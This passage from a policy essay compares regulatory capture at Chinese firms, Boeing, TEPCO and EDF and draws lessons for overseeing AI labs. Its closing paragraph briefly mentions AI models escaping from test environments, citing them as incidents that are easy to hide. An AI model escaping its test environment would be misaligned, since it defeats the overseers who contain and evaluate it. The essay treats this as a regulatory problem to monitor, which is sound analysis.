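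This seems to happen because connections keep inspectors away until somebody dies. Among companies whose connections changed during the study, newspapers reported no major violations at connected companies in years without deaths, but connected and unconnected companies did equally badly in years with deaths. This evidence is weaker than the death rates, because violations were rare and chance alone would produce such a gap about 11 percent of the time.

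Inspections add a penalty that the inequality for a lab's choice leaves out. When the prize for being first was 150, a lab skipped its extra month of testing because the gain of 24 was below the cost of 30. Suppose a law requires the testing, and an inspector catches half of the labs that skip it and fines them 20. Avoiding the expected penalty of 10 raises the gain from testing to 34, so the lab does it. If a friend in government keeps the inspector away, the gain falls back to 24 and the lab skips the testing, even if it would lose as much as before in an accident.

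In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, shares of politically connected companies in China fell by more than 8 percent relative to those of unconnected companies that had also had a fatal accident. But in 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connection in the year after such an accident, the connected executive moved to another senior job. An executive who expects that outcome has less reason to worry about an accident than the shareholders do.

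Executives were not assigned to companies at random, so other explanations are possible. Connected managers might be incompetent, but their companies made higher profits. Unconnected companies might hide more deaths, but accidents that killed at least three people are harder to hide, and these were also more than three times as common at connected companies. Companies might also hire former officials because they expect accidents and want help afterward, but then the connections should have reduced the fall in share prices, and they did not. Fisman and Wang still describe their evidence as suggestive.

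### Making inspectors' careers depend on safety

In 2005, Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules. The central government already set a ceiling on deaths for each province, and the new rules blocked the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials who missed their targets. After a province adopted such a rule, the gap in death rates between politically connected and unconnected companies almost disappeared.

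Fisman and Wang explain this with a model of an inspector who has to decide whether an inspection is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the chance that a company that skips safety spending has a fatal accident in one period, and *D* the damage to the inspector's career if it does. The model has two periods, and a company that has an accident in the first behaves safely in the second. If the inspector ignores a careless company, the expected damage to his career is therefore

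*pD* + (1 − *p*)*pD* = *p*(2 − *p*)*D*

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *D* is 100, which makes the expected damage 19. An inspector faces a burden of 5, in time and effort, when he inspects an ordinary company, and 30 when he inspects one run by a former vice-mayor, because he may offend powerful people. He therefore has a reason to inspect only the ordinary company. If a promotion rule doubles *D* to 200, the expected damage rises to 38, and he has a reason to inspect both.

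The rules were only a partial remedy. Deaths were falling across the country anyway, and provinces with more coal mining were more likely to adopt the rules. After the rules came in, connected companies also received fewer pollution fines than unconnected ones, which suggests they began using their connections to avoid environmental rules instead. An official whose career depends on reducing one kind of harm may become more lenient about other kinds.

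### What a White House meeting is worth

In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Brown and Huang studied a closer parallel to a lab leader's access to a president. They matched White House visitor logs with the names of top executives at 1,500 large American companies and found 2,401 meetings with federal officials between 2009 and 2015. From one day before a meeting to ten days after, the company's shares gained about 0.38 percent more than expected. The gain was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the others.

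An earlier version of the study, which the Cato Institute published in summary, found no significant gain when a visit to the White House was canceled. This suggests that the gains after visits didn't arise just because executives visited when their companies were doing well anyway. Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 also made access to Obama's officials suddenly much less valuable. In the three days after the result, companies that had such access did about 0.70 percent worse than similar companies without it.

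After the meetings, companies with access received more government contracts and more favorable decisions from regulators than matched companies without access. The earlier version estimated that profits from the extra contracts explained only about 11 percent of the rise in share prices over a longer period, so most of the rise must have come from other sources, such as lighter regulation or early knowledge of government plans.

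At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026, a gain of 0.38 percent would be about $5.3 billion, or 27 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract. The average for ordinary companies may be a poor guide to a frontier lab, but it suggests that *F*, the value of a leader's favor, can be far larger than any contract a company wins.

Brown and Huang's study shows that access is valuable, but it did not measure accidents, and a favorable decision may free a company from a pointless rule. Fisman and Wang found that some connected companies are less careful about safety. Linking the two findings would require a study of White House visits and accidents. Trump made such a study harder by closing the visitor logs in April 2017, as Financial Advisor reported.

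### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the largest American maker of airliners and a major military supplier. On October 29, 2018, one of its new 737 MAX jets crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157.

In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The software relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the plane's nose and the oncoming air.

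Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. This is practical because the people who build a plane know it best, but they also depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

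Three episodes show what the arrangement allowed Boeing to do:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
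- In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.
- In March 2016, Boeing managers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

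Boeing had commercial reasons for all of this. It was racing to match a new Airbus plane and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

By December 2018, FAA analysts had predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, about one every two years, if Boeing did not fix MCAS. They assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond and expected a fix by July 2019, so it let the planes keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash.

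### Muilenburg's call to Trump

On March 12, 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned Trump. China and several other countries had already grounded the 737 MAX. *Boeing CEO Said to Assure Trump of 737 Safety in Call* (Sink and Johnsson, 2019) reports that Muilenburg told the president he was confident in the plane's safety. That evening the FAA said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". AFP (2019) reported that Muilenburg thought he had Trump's backing. The next day, Trump announced that the planes were grounded.

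The FAA had declared the plane fit to fly on March 11, before the call, so the call may not explain the agency's delay in grounding it. Wallace reported for CNN that some FAA engineers had recommended a grounding, while other data suggested that the two crashes had different causes. According to NBC San Diego, the inspector general found that waiting was consistent with the agency's practice of seeking detailed data before acting.

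Boeing supplied much of the evidence that changed the FAA's mind. On the morning of March 13, the company showed the agency's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, that the two flights had followed similar paths, and told him that investigators had found a part in the wreckage set in the position that allows MCAS to switch on. Bahrami told the committee that he went straight to the FAA's acting head and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. that day.

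The call therefore probably gained Boeing little or nothing. By then the danger was obvious to passengers and foreign regulators, and investors had cut about $27 billion from Boeing's value that week. Boeing's influence over the FAA mattered much more in earlier years, when only specialists were paying attention. The committee's staff found several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, and called the result regulatory capture.

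Fortune (2019) reported that Trump called Muilenburg again that December and that Muilenburg told him the software fix was ready. The FAA did not let the plane fly again until late 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests during the FAA's review of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

### TEPCO and Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electric utility, ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

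Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former government science adviser. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and concluded in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. The agency let TEPCO decide what to do. In 1993, another government body decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, and it asked the power companies to help write the justification.

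In 2008, TEPCO's engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, where the company had prepared for about 6 meters. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further instead of building defenses. TEPCO gave the regulator the estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

People disagree about how much blame TEPCO's leaders deserve. Japanese courts acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges doubted that the earthquake forecast behind the estimate was reliable enough to require the company to shut the plant. But if an independent regulator had seen the estimate in 2008, it could have demanded precautions cheaper than a shutdown, such as waterproof rooms for the generators.

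TEPCO's close ties to the state were mainly with ministry officials. Utilities hired retired officials, and both the companies and the ministry wanted the public to believe that the plants were safe. A new safety requirement would have cost the companies money and implied that the ministry had approved unsafe plants. Officials therefore had their own reason not to scrutinize the plants, even if no executive asked the prime minister for a favor.

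The Japanese government could not let TEPCO fail after the Fukushima accident, since the company supplied the Tokyo region with electricity and owed enormous compensation. The government took majority control of it in 2012 and helped finance the payments. If an essential company's managers expect such a rescue, they have less to fear from an accident. The government also replaced the nuclear regulator with a new authority outside the industry ministry.

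### EDF's cracked pipes

The French utility EDF was at least as close to its government as TEPCO was to Japan's, but it shut down reactors before anyone was hurt. The French state owned about 84 percent of EDF in 2021, and the president appointed its chief executive. EDF's reactors normally produced about 70 percent of the country's electricity.

In late 2021, during a routine ten-year inspection at the Civaux plant, EDF found cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor in an accident. On December 15, it announced that it would also shut down three other reactors of the same design. It then found similar cracks in a reactor of a different type. By spring 2022, 12 of EDF's 56 reactors were offline for inspections or repairs related to the cracks, and others were down for ordinary maintenance.

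The timing was very bad for the government, because gas prices were already high and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. EDF's nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, its lowest level in more than 30 years. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year, partly because it had to buy expensive power to replace the lost output and the government made it sell electricity cheaply.

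France's nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, was independent of the ministries. The president appointed three of its five commissioners, and the head of each house of parliament appointed one. Commissioners served a single six-year term, so they could not win reappointment by pleasing the politicians who chose them. ASN could also order reactors to stop, and in September 2017 it made EDF shut down all four at Tricastin until the company strengthened a canal embankment that might have collapsed in an earthquake.

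However, EDF, not ASN, decided on the shutdowns of December 2021 after finding the cracks, and ASN supported the decision. EDF had strong reasons of its own to be careful, because many of its reactors were nearly identical and a serious accident at one could have closed them all. EDF also knew that ASN could stop the reactors if EDF didn't, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the decision was.

The authority's influence is easier to see afterwards. EDF needed ASN's agreement on inspections and repairs, and in July 2022 ASN judged the company's plan appropriate. In March 2023, after EDF reported a crack 23 millimeters deep in a pipe wall 27 millimeters thick, ASN told it to revise the plan. Ministers had meanwhile pressed EDF to restart its reactors for the winter. ASN's one concession, in the summer of 2022, was to let some plants temporarily discharge warmer water into rivers, which relaxed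 environmental limits but not reactor safety requirements.

### What separates the cases

| | Boeing | TEPCO | EDF | American AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked safety | The FAA, partly through Boeing's employees | An agency of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | An authority independent of ministries | Officials who answer to the president, and auditors hired by the labs |
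| Could outsiders see the danger before an accident? | Hardly; Boeing held the key test results | Hardly; TEPCO held back its estimate | Yes; routine inspections revealed the cracks | Sometimes |
| Could the state replace the company? | Not easily | No | No | Yes, for most uses |

EDF differs from the other two most clearly in the independence of its regulator. American AI labs are in a position closer to Boeing's. The auditors they hire under the Accord have more freedom than a Boeing engineer, but a lab can still replace an auditor who finds too much. Government reviewers don't depend on the labs for their pay, but they answer to a president who wants American labs to win. An AI authority on the French model would need commissioners with fixed terms, its own experts and the power to stop a release.

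The nuclear regulator's independence would have achieved much less if nobody had known about the cracks. EDF's inspectors could measure them with ultrasound and compare their depth with the thickness of the pipe. There is no agreed way to measure how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe, and labs hold much of the evidence, as Boeing did with its simulator test. A duty to disclose test results would have to cover models that labs never release, and an AI regulator would still need staff who could recognize an important result.

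A regulator faces more pressure when the state can't replace the company being regulated, but that doesn't explain the difference between France and Japan, because France depended on EDF even more than Japan depended on TEPCO. In 2013, ASN advised France to keep enough spare generating capacity to shut down several reactors at once if they shared a serious defect. Without spare capacity, a regulator has to choose between an unsafe plant and a blackout. A regulator would face a similar choice if hospitals and banks relied on a single AI model that turned out to be dangerous.

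For now, the US government can replace one lab's model with another's fairly easily, as it did with Anthropic's in February 2026. It could punish a reckless lab this way, but it used this power against Anthropic, which had kept two restrictions. Being replaceable makes a company follow the state's priorities, which helps safety only if safety is one of them. Replacing a lab could also become harder if it pulls far ahead of the others or if government offices build their work around its models.

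Another idea, taken from China's promotion rules, is to make officials' careers depend on the accidents they fail to prevent. This would be difficult to apply to AI because there are so few accidents to count. Fisman and Wang had 199 cases of a company with at least one death in a given year. If each of five AI labs had a 1 percent chance of a severe accident every year, it would take almost 4,000 years to reach that number, and an official could neglect AI safety for an entire career without missing an accident target.

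Governments could count lesser incidents instead, such as models escaping from test environments. These are more common than deaths but much easier to hide, and a lab that looks hard for them will report more than one that doesn't. An official rewarded for a low count might prefer the lab that doesn't look hard. It would be safer to judge officials on whether they carried out inspections and followed up on what they found. Even then, nobody knows whether the labs with the fewest small incidents are the least likely to cause a catastrophe.
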